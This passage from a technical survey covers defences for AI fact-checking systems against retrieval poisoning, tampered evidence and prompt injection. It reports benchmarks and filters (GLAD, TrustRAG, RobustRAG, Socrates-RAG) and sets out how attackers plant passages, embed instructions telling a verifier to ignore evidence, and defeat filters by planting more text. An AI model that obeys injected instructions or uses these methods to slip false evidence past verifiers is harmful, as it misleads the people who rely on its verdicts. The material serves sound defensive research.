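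The defender can shorten the queue by running the verifier on both the submitted claim and its restatement, and sending a flagged claim to a person only when the verdicts differ. Differing verdicts mean that one of the two wordings has misled the system, and a reviewer who sees both can often tell which. Matching verdicts are weaker evidence because both may be wrong, especially if the search retrieved the same misleading page for each wording.

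## Filtering and weighing the retrieved evidence

Repairing the claim doesn't help if the search returns a misleading document. The defender also has to discard suspicious documents or limit how much each one can affect the verdict.

### How much damage false documents do

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, measured how false evidence affects current language models. Their benchmark has 638 claims about politics, entertainment, science, medicine, history and everyday matters. The verifier read three documents for each claim, and the researchers replaced none, one, two or all three with false ones. They prepared the false documents independently of the verifiers and gave every verification method the same ones. This resembles a transfer attack in that the documents were not adjusted to a particular target, but the researchers did not improve them on a surrogate either.

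Some of the false documents were newly written articles. Others were real documents in which the attacker had changed names, quantities, dates or causal links while keeping the style, which the study calls tampering. Still others looked like official documents but contained an injected instruction for the verifier to ignore the other evidence and return a particular verdict.

The table compares three ways of using the documents. A direct verifier reads them all and gives one judgment. RAFTS writes an argument for each side before judging, and STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages.

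| Model and method | Attack | No false documents | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, direct | Tampering | 52.7% | 39.2% | 30.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | Tampering | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4, RAFTS | Tampering | 51.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4, STEEL | Tampering | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | Injected instruction | 50.2% | 40.9% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
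| GPT-5.4, STEEL | Injected instruction | 53.9% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 42.8% |

Accuracy was low even on genuine evidence because the verifier had to pick the exact verdict from six options, such as "mostly true" or "half true". With partial credit for near misses, the direct DeepSeek verifier scored 84.4 out of 100 on the same claims.

STEEL with GPT-5.4 almost entirely ignored injected instructions until all three documents contained them, but it did worse than the direct verifier when documents were tampered with. Wang and colleagues credit the staged procedure for STEEL's resistance to injection, because it can detect text that looks like an instruction and separates the final decision from the raw documents. A tampered news report contains no instruction-like text to detect, so a defender who tests only with injected instructions could easily conclude, wrongly, that STEEL is safe.

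RAFTS with GPT-5.4 lost more than 40 points when a single document was tampered with. Its score with partial credit fell less, from 82.5 to 61.4, so many of its wrong verdicts were near misses. Writing a case for each side may give one false document as much space as two genuine ones, which would push the verdict towards the middle. This explanation is a guess, and RAFTS with DeepSeek fell only to 31.5%.

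More elaborate checking did not reliably protect against tampering either. SAFE, which splits a claim into single facts and checks each one, needed about 8,400 tokens per correct verdict on clean evidence with DeepSeek, while the direct verifier needed 2,000. With one tampered document, SAFE was right on 27.1% of claims, compared with 39.2% for the direct verifier.

When all three documents are false, as in the last column of the table, a filter has no genuine evidence to keep, and the best a system can do is answer that the claim can't be decided. The benchmark counts that answer as an error if the claim has a definite verdict. The columns for one and two false documents are therefore more useful for judging a defence.

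#### An earlier warning from FEVER

Researchers had seen the same problem before verifiers searched the web. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022), Du, Bosselut and Manning used Grover, a model that writes imitation news articles, to produce ten articles for each claim. They added these to FEVER's Wikipedia collection and tested three verifiers on claims labelled "refuted" or "not enough information". The accuracy of one verifier, CorefBERT, fell from 73.1% to 28.6%, or to 34.8% when only one planted sentence could reach it.

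Planted text did much more damage when no genuine evidence contradicted it. Another verifier, MLA, fell from 78.7% to 71.8% on refuted claims, but from 73.1% to 31.9% on claims for which Wikipedia has no answer. This makes planted text especially dangerous for breaking news, where there is often no evidence to contradict it.

Du and colleagues also replaced the Grover articles with 74 million real news and web documents on related topics. The real documents lowered CorefBERT's accuracy by less than three points, so writing text for a specific claim makes the attack much more effective. But the Grover articles may have matched the claims unusually well, because the researchers gave Grover the exact claim as the article's title and assumed in the retrieval step that the attacker would name the right entities.

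Crowd workers were poor at spotting the planted text. Reading five pieces of evidence at a time, they found only 23.6% of the machine-written ones, and about half of the pieces they flagged were genuine. Sending suspicious evidence to untrained reviewers would not solve the problem. Grover, which generated the planted text, is also far weaker than the models an attacker can now use.

### Comparing the documents with one another

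A perplexity filter, which rejects improbable text, is of little use here because the perplexities of the planted passages in *Fact2Fiction* largely overlapped with those of genuine evidence. Most evidence filters instead compare the retrieved documents with each other. They need no collection of known attacks, but they rely on an assumption about how false documents differ from genuine ones.

*TrustRAG* (2025), a defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved text, relies on the assumption that planted passages resemble each other because the same attacker wrote them to push the same conclusion. It turns each document into a vector, uses K-means clustering to divide the vectors into two groups by similarity, and discards a suspicious group. In later stages, the language model compares the remaining documents with its own knowledge and resolves conflicts between them.

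Clustering alone can miss a lone planted document, because it has no near-copies to be grouped with. When the developers removed the stage in which the model assesses the documents, attacks succeeded 19% to 32% of the time at a poisoning rate of 20%, compared with 2% to 12% at higher poisoning rates. They found the stage that resolves conflicts to be the most important part of the defence.

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) introduces RAGDefender, which also removes likely false passages before the language model reads them. It uses lightweight machine-learning methods and doesn't depend on a particular retriever or model. It groups documents by the words they share, treats the densest group as suspect, and scores documents by how their embeddings relate to those of the other documents.

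#### GLAD's two suspicion scores

Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, make nearly the opposite assumption, that a false sentence should differ slightly from the other retrieved sentences. It has to resemble the claim to be retrieved, but it contradicts the genuine evidence. Their filter, GLAD, retrieves 20 sentences for a claim, gives each a suspicion score and passes on the ten with the lowest scores.

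The geometric part of the score uses the embeddings that the retriever has already computed. For sentence i, with vector v(i), in a set of k sentences:

coherence(i) = Σ over other sentences j of cos(v(i), v(j)) / (k − 1)

geometric suspicion(i) = 1 − coherence(i)

The lexical part looks at the words. GLAD represents each sentence by TF-IDF, which gives a high weight to words that are frequent in that sentence but rare in the others, and sorts the sentences into three clusters. It treats the largest cluster as the genuine topic. Then

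lexical suspicion(i) = 0.6 × distance(i) + 0.4 × (1 − size(i)/k)

Here distance(i) is how far sentence i lies from the centre of the largest cluster, and size(i) is the number of sentences in its cluster.

Suppose the 20 sentences form clusters of 14, 4 and 2. A sentence in the smallest cluster that is 0.9 from the centre of the largest cluster scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.90. A sentence in the largest cluster that is 0.5 from that centre scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42.

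GLAD rescales each kind of score so that the lowest in the set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and then takes the average:

suspicion(i) = 0.5 × geometric(i) + 0.5 × lexical(i)

If the lexical scores in the set run from 0.40 to 0.90, the two sentences above get rescaled lexical scores of 1.00 and 0.04. If their rescaled geometric scores are 0.70 and 0.30, their final scores are 0.85 and 0.17, and GLAD would probably drop the first sentence. This calculation doesn't require running a neural network again.

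### What the filters recovered

Qazi and colleagues tested the three filters on RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, two datasets of real claims with evidence from web reports. RAWFC has three possible verdicts and LIAR-RAW has six. For every training claim, the open language model Gemma 3 wrote five false sentences of 15 to 25 words, each with a different tactic. For the true claim that Amazon had asked the public for donations to pay for contractors' sick leave, one false sentence cited official company statements and another cited internal audits that had found no such campaign.

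The false sentences made up 3.1% of the training evidence in RAWFC and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW. But they were written to resemble the claims, and they made up 35.2% of one retriever's top-ten results for LIAR-RAW.

The verifier was DeBERTa, a classifier of roughly BERT's size. The table gives its average F1 over five random seeds and, in brackets, the share of false sentences that each filter removed. Nomic and Qwen are retrievers.

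| Dataset and retriever | Clean | Poisoned | TrustRAG | RAGDefender | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.545 (68%) | 0.507 (27%) | 0.570 (85%) |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 (72%) | 0.533 (29%) | 0.563 (86%) |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.201 (55%) | 0.151 (35%) | 0.236 (72%) |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.226 (54%) | 0.137 (38%) | 0.239 (70%) |

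GLAD removed the most poison in all four settings. On clean evidence, it changed the average F1 by at most 0.012, from 0.574 to 0.562. Every change was smaller than the ordinary variation between seeds, so a defender could leave GLAD on even when there is no attack.

To show how much of the damage a filter undoes, Qazi and colleagues calculate

recovery = (F1 defended − F1 poisoned) / (F1 clean − F1 poisoned)

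For GLAD on LIAR-RAW with the Nomic retriever, this is

(0.236 − 0.140) / (0.271 − 0.140) = 0.096 / 0.131 = 0.73

GLAD thus recovered about 73% of the loss, compared with 47% for TrustRAG and 8% for RAGDefender. The 73% estimate is imprecise because GLAD's F1 in this setting had a standard deviation of 0.022 over the five seeds, and a change of that size moves the recovery by 17 percentage points.

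The formula is much less useful when the attack does little harm. On RAWFC with the same retriever, GLAD's recovery is about 138%, because the poison lowered F1 by only 0.037 and the scores vary by nearly that much between seeds. A high recovery also doesn't imply a good verifier, since F1 on LIAR-RAW would be only 0.271 even if all the damage were undone.

#### What the test leaves open

The verifier was trained on evidence poisoned with false sentences, but the evidence for the test claims was clean. The F1 scores therefore measure how well the filters protect training, not how often they prevent a wrong verdict when a search retrieves a false page. The detection rates are more relevant to live searches, since a filter would look for the same kind of sentence in the same way.

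The filters cut 20 sentences to ten, so dropping ten at random would remove half of the poison on average. GLAD removed 70% to 86%, which is 20 to 36 points better than chance, while RAGDefender removed only 27% to 38%, which is worse than chance. RAGDefender apparently tended to keep the false sentences and discard genuine ones. According to Qazi and colleagues, its developers had reported a detection rate of 94%, but against unnatural-sounding passages that a computer had optimised for retrieval.

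GLAD's lexical score did even worse when used alone, with a detection rate of 17–27%. But adding it to the geometric score raised the detection rate from 57–78% to 70–86%. The lexical score may correctly identify genuine sentences that the geometric score wrongly flags, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

The comparison with TrustRAG is not quite fair, because Qazi and colleagues used only its clustering step. This ensures that the filters use equal resources, but it leaves out the conflict resolution that TrustRAG's developers considered most important.

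The attacker did not know about GLAD and did not use a surrogate to improve the sentences. Qazi and colleagues suggest that an informed attacker could match the vocabulary of the genuine evidence, and they call testing this the most pressing next step.

An attacker could also defeat the geometric score by planting more text. Suppose planted sentences have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other, genuine sentences have 0.7 to each other, and the average similarity between a planted and a genuine sentence is 0.5. With five planted sentences among 20, a planted sentence has a coherence of (4 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.5) / 19 = 0.56 and a genuine one has 0.65, so the planted ones look suspicious. With 15 planted sentences, coherence is 0.72 for a planted sentence and 0.54 for a genuine one, so the filter removes the genuine evidence first.

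The same thing can happen without an attacker. If many pages repeat a rumour and one page corrects it, the correction is the outlier.

### Clustering in systems that plan their own searches

*Fact2Fiction* tests fact-checking systems when false evidence is present as they reach their verdict. It targets DEFAME and InFact, which use language models to break a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. The attack imitates this by writing up to ten smaller questions of its own, choosing a misleading answer to each, and planting short passages that give those answers.

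One claim was that a new food law in New Zealand bans gardening. The system's justification had stressed that personal gardening was free of restrictions. The attack used this justification to invent registration rules that would severely limit personal gardening, whereas a cruder passage would simply say that the law restricts gardening.

For each claim, the researchers planted passages equal to 1% of the genuine evidence, or about eight on average. They counted an attack as successful if it reversed a correct verdict. Their first defence was to have the system check a paraphrase of the claim instead of the wording the attacker had prepared for. Their second was to split the retrieved passages into two groups with K-means, as TrustRAG does, and remove the denser one.

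| System | Attack | No defence | Paraphrased claim | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 34.2% | 10.0% |
| DEFAME | Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 39.4% | 26.0% |
| InFact | PoisonedRAG | 35.8% | 35.4% | 13.9% |
| InFact | Fact2Fiction | 46.0% | 39.4% | 26.6% |

Clustering cut the success of PoisonedRAG by well over half. It worked less well against Fact2Fiction, probably because Fact2Fiction's passages answer different questions and so are less alike than PoisonedRAG's, which all address the main claim. This is consistent with clustering's weakness against a single planted document.

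The remaining errors were more common than the last column suggests. With clustering in place, DEFAME and InFact still gave a wrong verdict of some kind on about 47% of claims under Fact2Fiction. In many cases the system no longer endorsed the attacker's conclusion but failed to reach the right one. Some of these errors may have occurred because the filter removed genuine evidence, or because results ordinarily vary between runs. A run with the filter but no attack would help to separate these causes, but the study doesn't include one.

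Breaking a claim into smaller questions offers some protection against attacks that weren't designed for it. At a poisoning rate of 8%, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 57.4% of claims against a simple system that searched for the claim itself, compared with 42.4% against DEFAME and 45.3% against InFact, which both break claims down. Fact2Fiction removed most of that advantage. Under Fact2Fiction at the same rate, 95.1% of the evidence that DEFAME retrieved was planted, far too much for comparing passages with one another to help.

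Hiding the justification would make this query attack harder. Without the step that uses the justification to decide which questions should get the most passages, success against InFact fell from 46.0% to 33.6% at the 1% rate. But users need the justification to judge the verdict, and a transfer attacker does not need it.

### Removing one document at a time

A filter can also ask what each document does to the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, run the language model once with all the retrieved documents and then once more for each document with that document left out. Each document i gets the score

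A(i) = (1 − s(i)) + λ × max(0, ΔH(i))

Here s(i) is the similarity between the model's answer with all the documents and its answer without document i. ΔH(i) is how much the model's uncertainty falls when document i is removed, and λ is 0.5. The filter discards the document with the highest score. With five documents, this takes six runs of the model instead of one.

Kumar and colleagues combine this filter with adversarial training of the retriever. For each training question, a language model rewrites the correct passage to include false facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning, and the retriever learns to rank the original above the rewrite. At a poisoning rate of 10%, attacks on a set of general-knowledge questions succeeded 7.2% of the time with the trained retriever alone. With the filter added, the measured success rate was zero in every completed test.

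However, the attack was mild. Even without any defence, it never succeeded against BM25, a simple word-matching retriever, at poisoning rates up to 20%. Kumar and colleagues also say the method is not meant to stop injected instructions or attacks optimised with the model's gradients.

They did not test fact verification, and the formula suggests two problems there. Suppose a system retrieves one sentence that describes Telemundo as Spanish-language and four irrelevant ones. Removing the useful sentence changes the answer from "refuted" to "not enough information". If the similarity between those answers is 0.4, the useful sentence scores at least 0.6, while the irrelevant ones score close to zero. The filter would then discard the only evidence that settles the claim, even without an attack.

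The other problem arises when an attacker plants several passages with the same message. Removing one of them changes little because the others still support the false answer, so each planted passage gets a low score.

### Reading documents separately and voting

When a verifier reads all the documents together, one persuasive page can change how it interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) introduces RobustRAG to prevent this. The language model answers from each document, or small group of documents, separately, so a planted document can directly change only the answer from its own group. A fixed rule then combines the answers.

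For a task with a short list of possible answers, such as fact verification, the rule can be a simple majority. Suppose ten documents produce seven votes for "refuted" and three for "supported". If an attacker replaces one of the seven, the count becomes 6 to 4 and the verdict stands. Replacing two makes it 5 to 5, a tie. In general, a verdict is safe against r replaced documents if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2r

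The factor of two is there because each replacement can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up.

Xiang and colleagues mostly consider an attacker who adds documents without changing the existing ones. If the system reads the top ten results, one planted page pushes out the page ranked tenth. The verdict is then safe if the winner leads by more than one vote among the remaining nine. If the lost page had voted for the winner, those nine votes are 6 to 3, and the lead of three is enough. With two planted pages, the remaining votes could be 5 to 3. That lead only equals the number of planted pages, so the attacker can again force a tie.

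This is the same kind of certificate as the one for random smoothing, but it covers changes to the evidence rather than the claim. It holds whatever the planted page contains, including text refined on a surrogate model.

On 100 multiple-choice questions about recent news, with ten Google results for each, majority voting gave answers certified to be correct for 69% to 71% of questions even if an attacker planted one page. Without an attack, its accuracy was 78% to 81%. Voting took only 1.63 times as long as reading all the pages together, because each of its ten inputs was shorter.

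#### When the guarantee applies

The certificate depends on how many planted documents reach the verifier, which the defender has to assume. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker will rarely control many of the top results of a good search engine. That may be true for a popular topic, but it is less likely for an obscure claim that few genuine pages discuss. Retrievers found nearly all of ADMIT's planted passages, for example. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on questions with short free-text answers, certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were false.

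The method also needs several documents that each settle the question alone, which many claims don't have. For a typical FEVER claim, one Wikipedia sentence decides the verdict and the other results are irrelevant. If a verifier reads ten results for a false claim separately, it should vote "refuted" once and "not enough information" nine times. The system would then certify a wrong verdict, as with smoothing.

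The obvious repair is to ignore "not enough information" votes whenever any document gives a definite verdict. Xiang and colleagues similarly discard "I don't know" responses when generating free-text answers. With this repair, the verifier works, since the genuine sentence wins by one vote to none, but it has almost no guarantee against attack, since a single planted page is enough to tie the vote.

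Claims that combine facts from two pages are even harder, because neither page alone is enough to check the whole claim. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting questions of this kind into simpler ones and voting on each. A verifier could do the same with the parts of a claim, but each part would need its own set of independent documents.

No one appears to have tested voting on a benchmark such as GPE, though it would be easy to do. If three documents each lead to the right verdict, tampering with one still leaves a two-to-one majority for that verdict. Such a test would show how many real claims have evidence that strong.

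### Giving sources different weights

Equal votes make sense only if the documents are independent. Ten pages that repeat one press release are evidence from a single source, and an attacker can post the same text on several sites. A system can limit this by allowing one vote per publisher and merging near-copies. GPE links 11,313 pieces of evidence to 4,120 publishers, so it can be used to study the problem. Limiting votes by publisher makes the attack harder, but an attacker can still get five votes by registering five websites.

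The system can also give reliable sources more weight. If an encyclopaedia counts three times as much as an unknown website, two unknown sites can't outvote it. *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) describes a method of this kind called ReliabilityRAG. It obtains an answer from each document separately, identifies which answers contradict each other, and looks for the largest consistent set, favouring documents that rank highly in the search or have a high reliability score.

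Search rank is a doubtful measure of reliability when somebody is trying to manipulate it. For that reason, Xiang and colleagues use neither search rank nor publication dates. ADMIT and Fact2Fiction both begin their planted passages with likely search queries so that the passages rank higher. A list of trusted publishers is harder to manipulate, but it doesn't protect against tampering with a trusted page. Du and colleagues give the example of the Croatian Wikipedia, which nationalist editors had slanted for at least ten years. A system that trusted encyclopaedias would have trusted a false sentence there too.

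### Searching for the missing evidence

Filtering and voting can use only the documents that the search returned. If a claim attack or planted pages have pushed the decisive page out of the results, removing bad documents won't bring it back. The system has to search again, but repeating the original query may return more of the attacker's pages.

Zhao, Zou and Liu built Socrates-RAG, which chooses its next query by looking for a fact that would decide between the competing answers. They tested it on 48 cases about where an archive stores certain items, all fictional so that the language model could not answer from memory. Every case began with several coordinated pages that gave the same false location. The collection also contained an official record with the right answer, but it did not appear in the first results. The system could run two more searches, each returning three documents.

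Socrates-RAG answered 45 of the 48 cases correctly, while the same language model with ordinary search queries answered 38. Both methods solved all 24 cases in which one search could find the record. In the other 24, the first search revealed only the name of an archive or a rule, which the second query had to include. Socrates-RAG solved 21 of these, and ordinary searching solved 14. Ordinary searching often failed because its queries stayed general and returned the planted pages again.

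Zhao and colleagues also ran RobustRAG and TrustRAG on the initial documents. Neither answered any case correctly, as one would expect when all the relevant documents are false. RobustRAG gave wrong answers in all 48 cases, while TrustRAG gave wrong answers in 24 cases and declined to answer in the other 24.

The tests of Socrates-RAG used questions rather than claims, the pages followed templates, and the attacker had not prepared for the searches. The method also produced almost twice as much text as ordinary searching. Still, it suits fact verification well. For the Telemundo claim, a system that has found several pages calling the network English-language could identify what evidence would settle the matter, then search for the network's own programme schedule or its owner's annual report. If two such searches find nothing decisive, Socrates-RAG abstains, and a verifier could return "not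 enough information".

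## Checking that a measured gain is real

A defence can lower an attack's measured success without making the verifier harder to mislead. The attack may have been too weak, the defended verifier may be worse at judging claims in general, or the difference may be due to chance. A defender can test for these problems with seven checks.

| Check | Sign that the gain may not be real |
|---|---|
| 1. Run the same attacks on the same model without the defence | The undefended model resists them about as well |
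| 2. Report accuracy on unaltered claims beside accuracy under attack | Attack success falls, but the number of correct verdicts does not rise |
| 3. Use attacks and surrogates that played no part in building the defence | Most of the gain disappears |
| 4. Put a copy of the defence on the surrogate | Attack success climbs back towards the undefended level |
| 5. Run a query attack as well | It does worse than the transfer attack, or recovers once the attacker corrects the confidence scores |
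| 6. Calculate an interval and repeat the training from several random seeds | The interval includes zero, or the gain changes sign between seeds |
| 7. Remove each layer of the defence in turn | Removing a layer changes nothing |

### Comparing with simpler systems

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences for image classifiers and measured each one's gain as

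gain = accuracy under attack with the defence − accuracy under the same attack without it

One evaluation of nine defences used the same network architecture for almost all of them and left out adversarial training, which would have made it hard to tell where a gain came from. Seven of the nine improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points over the undefended model. Subtracting the undefended model's accuracy from the defended model's also shows when an attack is weak. If the undefended model already judges 99% of the adversarial examples correctly, a defended score of 99% is no gain.

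Fact-checking research often lacks even simpler comparisons. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems* tested nine models on four datasets, without attacks. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models, including the winner and runner-up of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition.

| Model | Reads evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 27.9% | 33.4% | 34.9% | 24.2% |
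| Logistic regression on the claim's words | No | 55.2% | 42.7% | 60.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with a word-matching search | Yes | 70.8% | 47.3% | 34.5% | 44.2% |
| SANCTUARY (runner-up) | Yes | 70.9% | 70.2% | 37.0% | 44.6% |
| AIC CTU (winner) | Yes | 60.6% | 56.6% | 39.7% | 45.2% |

ClimateCheck pairs social media posts with a collection of 394,269 scientific abstracts. On this dataset, a simple classifier that is not given the evidence beats both competition systems by more than 20 points. The study attributes this partly to misleading search results and partly to shortcuts in the claims.

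A claim-only classifier is a useful baseline for evidence attacks because it ignores evidence, so planting a page can't change its verdict. Suppose a defence keeps a verifier's accuracy on ClimateCheck at 40% under such an attack, while the undefended verifier falls to 20%. The gain is large, but the defended verifier is still much less accurate than the claim-only classifier.

A gain on one dataset may not hold on another. SANCTUARY is far ahead on SciFact but barely better than guessing on ClimateCheck. The ranking can also depend on the measure. On AVeriTeC, SANCTUARY has the higher accuracy, but AIC CTU has the higher official competition score, 0.536 to 0.220. A defender should choose the measure before seeing the results and repeat the test on at least one different kind of dataset.

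### Accuracy on unaltered claims

Many studies calculate attack success only over claims that the verifier judged correctly before the attack. A defence can therefore lower that rate by causing the verifier to misjudge the harder claims before any attack, which excludes them from the calculation.

| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 900 | 800 |
| Correct before, wrong after | 270 | 192 |
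| Attack success rate | 30% | 24% |
| Correct before and after | 630 | 608 |

Attack success falls by 6 points, but the defended verifier gives fewer correct verdicts both with and without an attack. The attack success rate no longer counts the 100 claims that the verifier newly gets wrong.

As with claim filters, a defence with a real gain can still cause more errors than it fixes when attacks are rare. If it corrects the verdict on 6% of attacked claims but makes the verdict wrong on 1% of unattacked claims, it breaks even only when about one claim in seven is an attack.

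### Attacks the defence has not seen

Defences usually work best against the attacks their developers used to build them. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured this with a film-review classifier in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained one version on examples from DeepWordBug, an attack that alters characters, and then ran four query attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, trained on DeepWordBug | Gain |
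|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 20.1% | 37.4% | 17.3 points |
| PWWS (words) | 20.4% | 26.1% | 5.7 points |
| TextFooler (words) | 17.8% | 22.4% | 4.5 points |
| BAE (words) | 31.4% | 34.7% | 3.4 points |

A developer who tested only with DeepWordBug would have overstated the protection against the other three attacks by a factor of three to five. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by 1.8 points.

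An attack can also be unfamiliar to the defence but too weak to test it. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that researchers often stop attacks too early. In their own tests, the attacks misled the surrogates almost immediately, but success against the target kept rising long afterwards. One attack's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for longer. But against one adversarially trained model, success peaked after about ten rounds.

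The attacks by Ou and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues rewrite a text only until the surrogate's verdict flips. A defender could continue rewriting past that point, save the versions from several later rounds, and make no further changes to them before running the target. The defender should then report the success rate for each round separately, because counting only the best version of each text gives the attacker extra tries.

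Suya and colleagues also recommend testing with harder attack goals, since almost any attack can succeed at an easy one. Against a verifier, the harder goal is to change "refuted" to "supported" rather than to cause any wrong verdict.

### An attacker with a copy of the defence

An attacker who knows which defence the target uses can build the same defence into the surrogate. Let g be a filter that cleans the claim and h a filter that removes suspicious evidence. The attacker then looks for a wording c′ that maximises

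Loss(s(g(c′), h(E(g(c′)))), y*)

Here s is the surrogate verifier, E is the search, and y* is the correct verdict. This adaptive attack is still a transfer attack because the attacker never uses the target's answers.

An attack crafted with a similar defence in place can undo most of a defence's apparent gain. Wang and colleagues tested eight image purifiers against two attacks. The attack crafted on the classifier alone succeeded on an average of 16% of images, while the one crafted through a ninth purifier succeeded on an average of 79%. The first attack relied partly on changes that purifiers remove, but crafting through a purifier favours changes that survive purification.

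The surrogate has to be a good enough copy of the defended model, or the test will be too easy for the defense to pass. Against DiffPure, one of the stronger purifiers, the attack succeeded on 63.6% of images when the surrogate used a similar purifier, but on only 7.4% when it used a simple blurring filter.

Adversarially trained models show the same problem on a smaller scale. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on 66 defended models that classify small photographs. The most damaging attack with ordinary surrogates lowered average accuracy by 4.6 points, while the most damaging one with a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.2. Keeping the defence secret would not help much, since in the researchers' game-theoretic analysis, revealing whether a model had a defence lowered the defender's accuracy by at most about one point.

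An attacker who does not know the defence can try to learn its effects by training the surrogate on the target's answers, as Mahmood and colleagues did in their adaptive attack. For a verifier, these queries would be ordinary claims, so a filter for strange text would not flag them.

For a fact-verification model, the copy depends on the layer:

- **Training.** The surrogate goes through the same adversarial training or debiasing, from a different random start.
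- **Claim filter.** Every candidate wording passes through the filter before the surrogate reads it. With a Unicode cleaner in place, lookalike characters stop working, and the search moves on to whole words and sentences.
- **Evidence filter.** The attacker discards any planted passage that the filter would remove. Nobody has yet tried this against GLAD.

Testing a defence against one adaptive attack is not enough to show that a gain is real. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tried their own adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all 13, and the researchers conclude that this kind of test cannot be automated. It would therefore help to have the attack designed by someone who did not build the defence and is motivated to break it.

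### Defences that only hide useful signals

Many query attacks use the target's confidence to decide which edits to keep. A model that is always extremely confident gives them almost nothing to work with, even if its verdicts are just as easy to change. To show this, Raina and colleagues rescaled a model's raw scores l before turning them into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(l(y)/T) / Σ over verdicts k of exp(l(k)/T)

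The number T is called the temperature. Suppose a verifier can only answer "supported" or "refuted", and its raw score for "refuted" is 3 higher than its score for "supported". At T = 1, its confidence in "refuted" is 95%. If an edit narrows the lead to 2, confidence falls to 88%, and the attacker knows the edit helped. At T = 0.1, confidence rounds to 100% both before and after the edit, so the attacker sees no progress, even though the verdict still flips at the same point as at T = 1.

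The table shows the effect on the film-review classifier. DDi is an adversarial training method that made the model overconfident as a side effect.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under TextFooler | After correcting the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 89.0% | 17.8% | Not applicable |
| Ordinary, low temperature | 99.98% | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
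| DDi adversarial training | 99.97% | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

The second model always gives the same verdict as the first, so its apparent gain of more than 36 points can't be real. DDi's gain almost vanished too. To remove this false gain, the attacker uses labelled, unaltered examples to find the temperature at which confidence best matches the true labels. The attacker then runs the search on the rescaled scores and submits the resulting examples to the original model.

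A transfer attack does not depend on the target's confidence, so it would immediately reveal the second model's weakness. Any example that misleads the ordinary model also misleads this one. The DDi model's weakness is harder to detect this way because its weights are different. Examples transferred from the ordinary model lowered DDi's accuracy, but less than the corrected query attack did. A transfer test alone would therefore have overstated DDi's robustness.

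A query attack should generally do at least as well as a transfer attack that is allowed the same edits, because the attacker has more information. If the query attack does worse, the defence is probably obstructing the search. A defender can check this by correcting the confidence scores, or by running a query attack that uses only the verdicts.

### When queries are limited

A defence that fails against unlimited queries may still be useful if the operator limits how many queries users can make. Fenaux and colleagues regard such limits as the main defence against query attacks. The results should therefore include attack success at several query limits, as in this hypothetical example.

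| Queries allowed per claim | Success, undefended | Success, defended |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (transfer only) | 30% | 24% |
| 10 | 55% | 35% |
| 50 | 90% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

On a platform that blocks users after 50 attempts, the defence prevents 40 successful attacks in every 100. Someone who looked only at the last row would miss this benefit and discard the defence.

An attack's success also depends on how much of the target's output the attacker can see. Suya and colleagues report that with 10,000 queries per image, the best attack using only the predicted label succeeds 20% of the time, while attacks using every confidence score almost always succeed. Hiding the scores may protect a verifier less than an image classifier, because an attacker can try whole new sentences. The attack by Bethany and colleagues needed only about ten true-or-false answers.

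Surrogates also help attackers stay within query limits. The Square attack, which needs no surrogate, used an average of 2,317 queries per image. When Suya and colleagues first crafted examples on four surrogates and ran Square only on those that failed to transfer, the average fell to 117 queries and the attack still succeeded every time. A test under a query limit should therefore start from transferred examples.

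That experiment also corrected an unfair comparison. A rival attack had beaten Square in its developers' tests, but only the rival had surrogates. When both used the same surrogates, the rival needed 1,242 queries, more than ten times as many as the combined attack. Comparisons between defences also need equally equipped attackers, because a defence looks better when tested against a poorly equipped one.

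### How many attacks are enough

Suppose attack success falls from 30% to 24%, measured on 1,000 attacks for each model. If the two sets of attacks are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is

6 points ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/1,000 + 0.24 × 0.76/1,000)

The margin of error is 3.9 points, so the true reduction plausibly lies between about 2 and 10 points. With only 100 attacks per model, the interval runs from −6 to 18 points. It includes zero, so the defence might have done nothing or even made the verifier easier to mislead.

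Running the same attacks on both models gives a much more precise answer. The results might look like this:

| | Misleads the defended model | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleads the undefended model | 220 | 80 | 300 |
| Does not | 20 | 680 | 700 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

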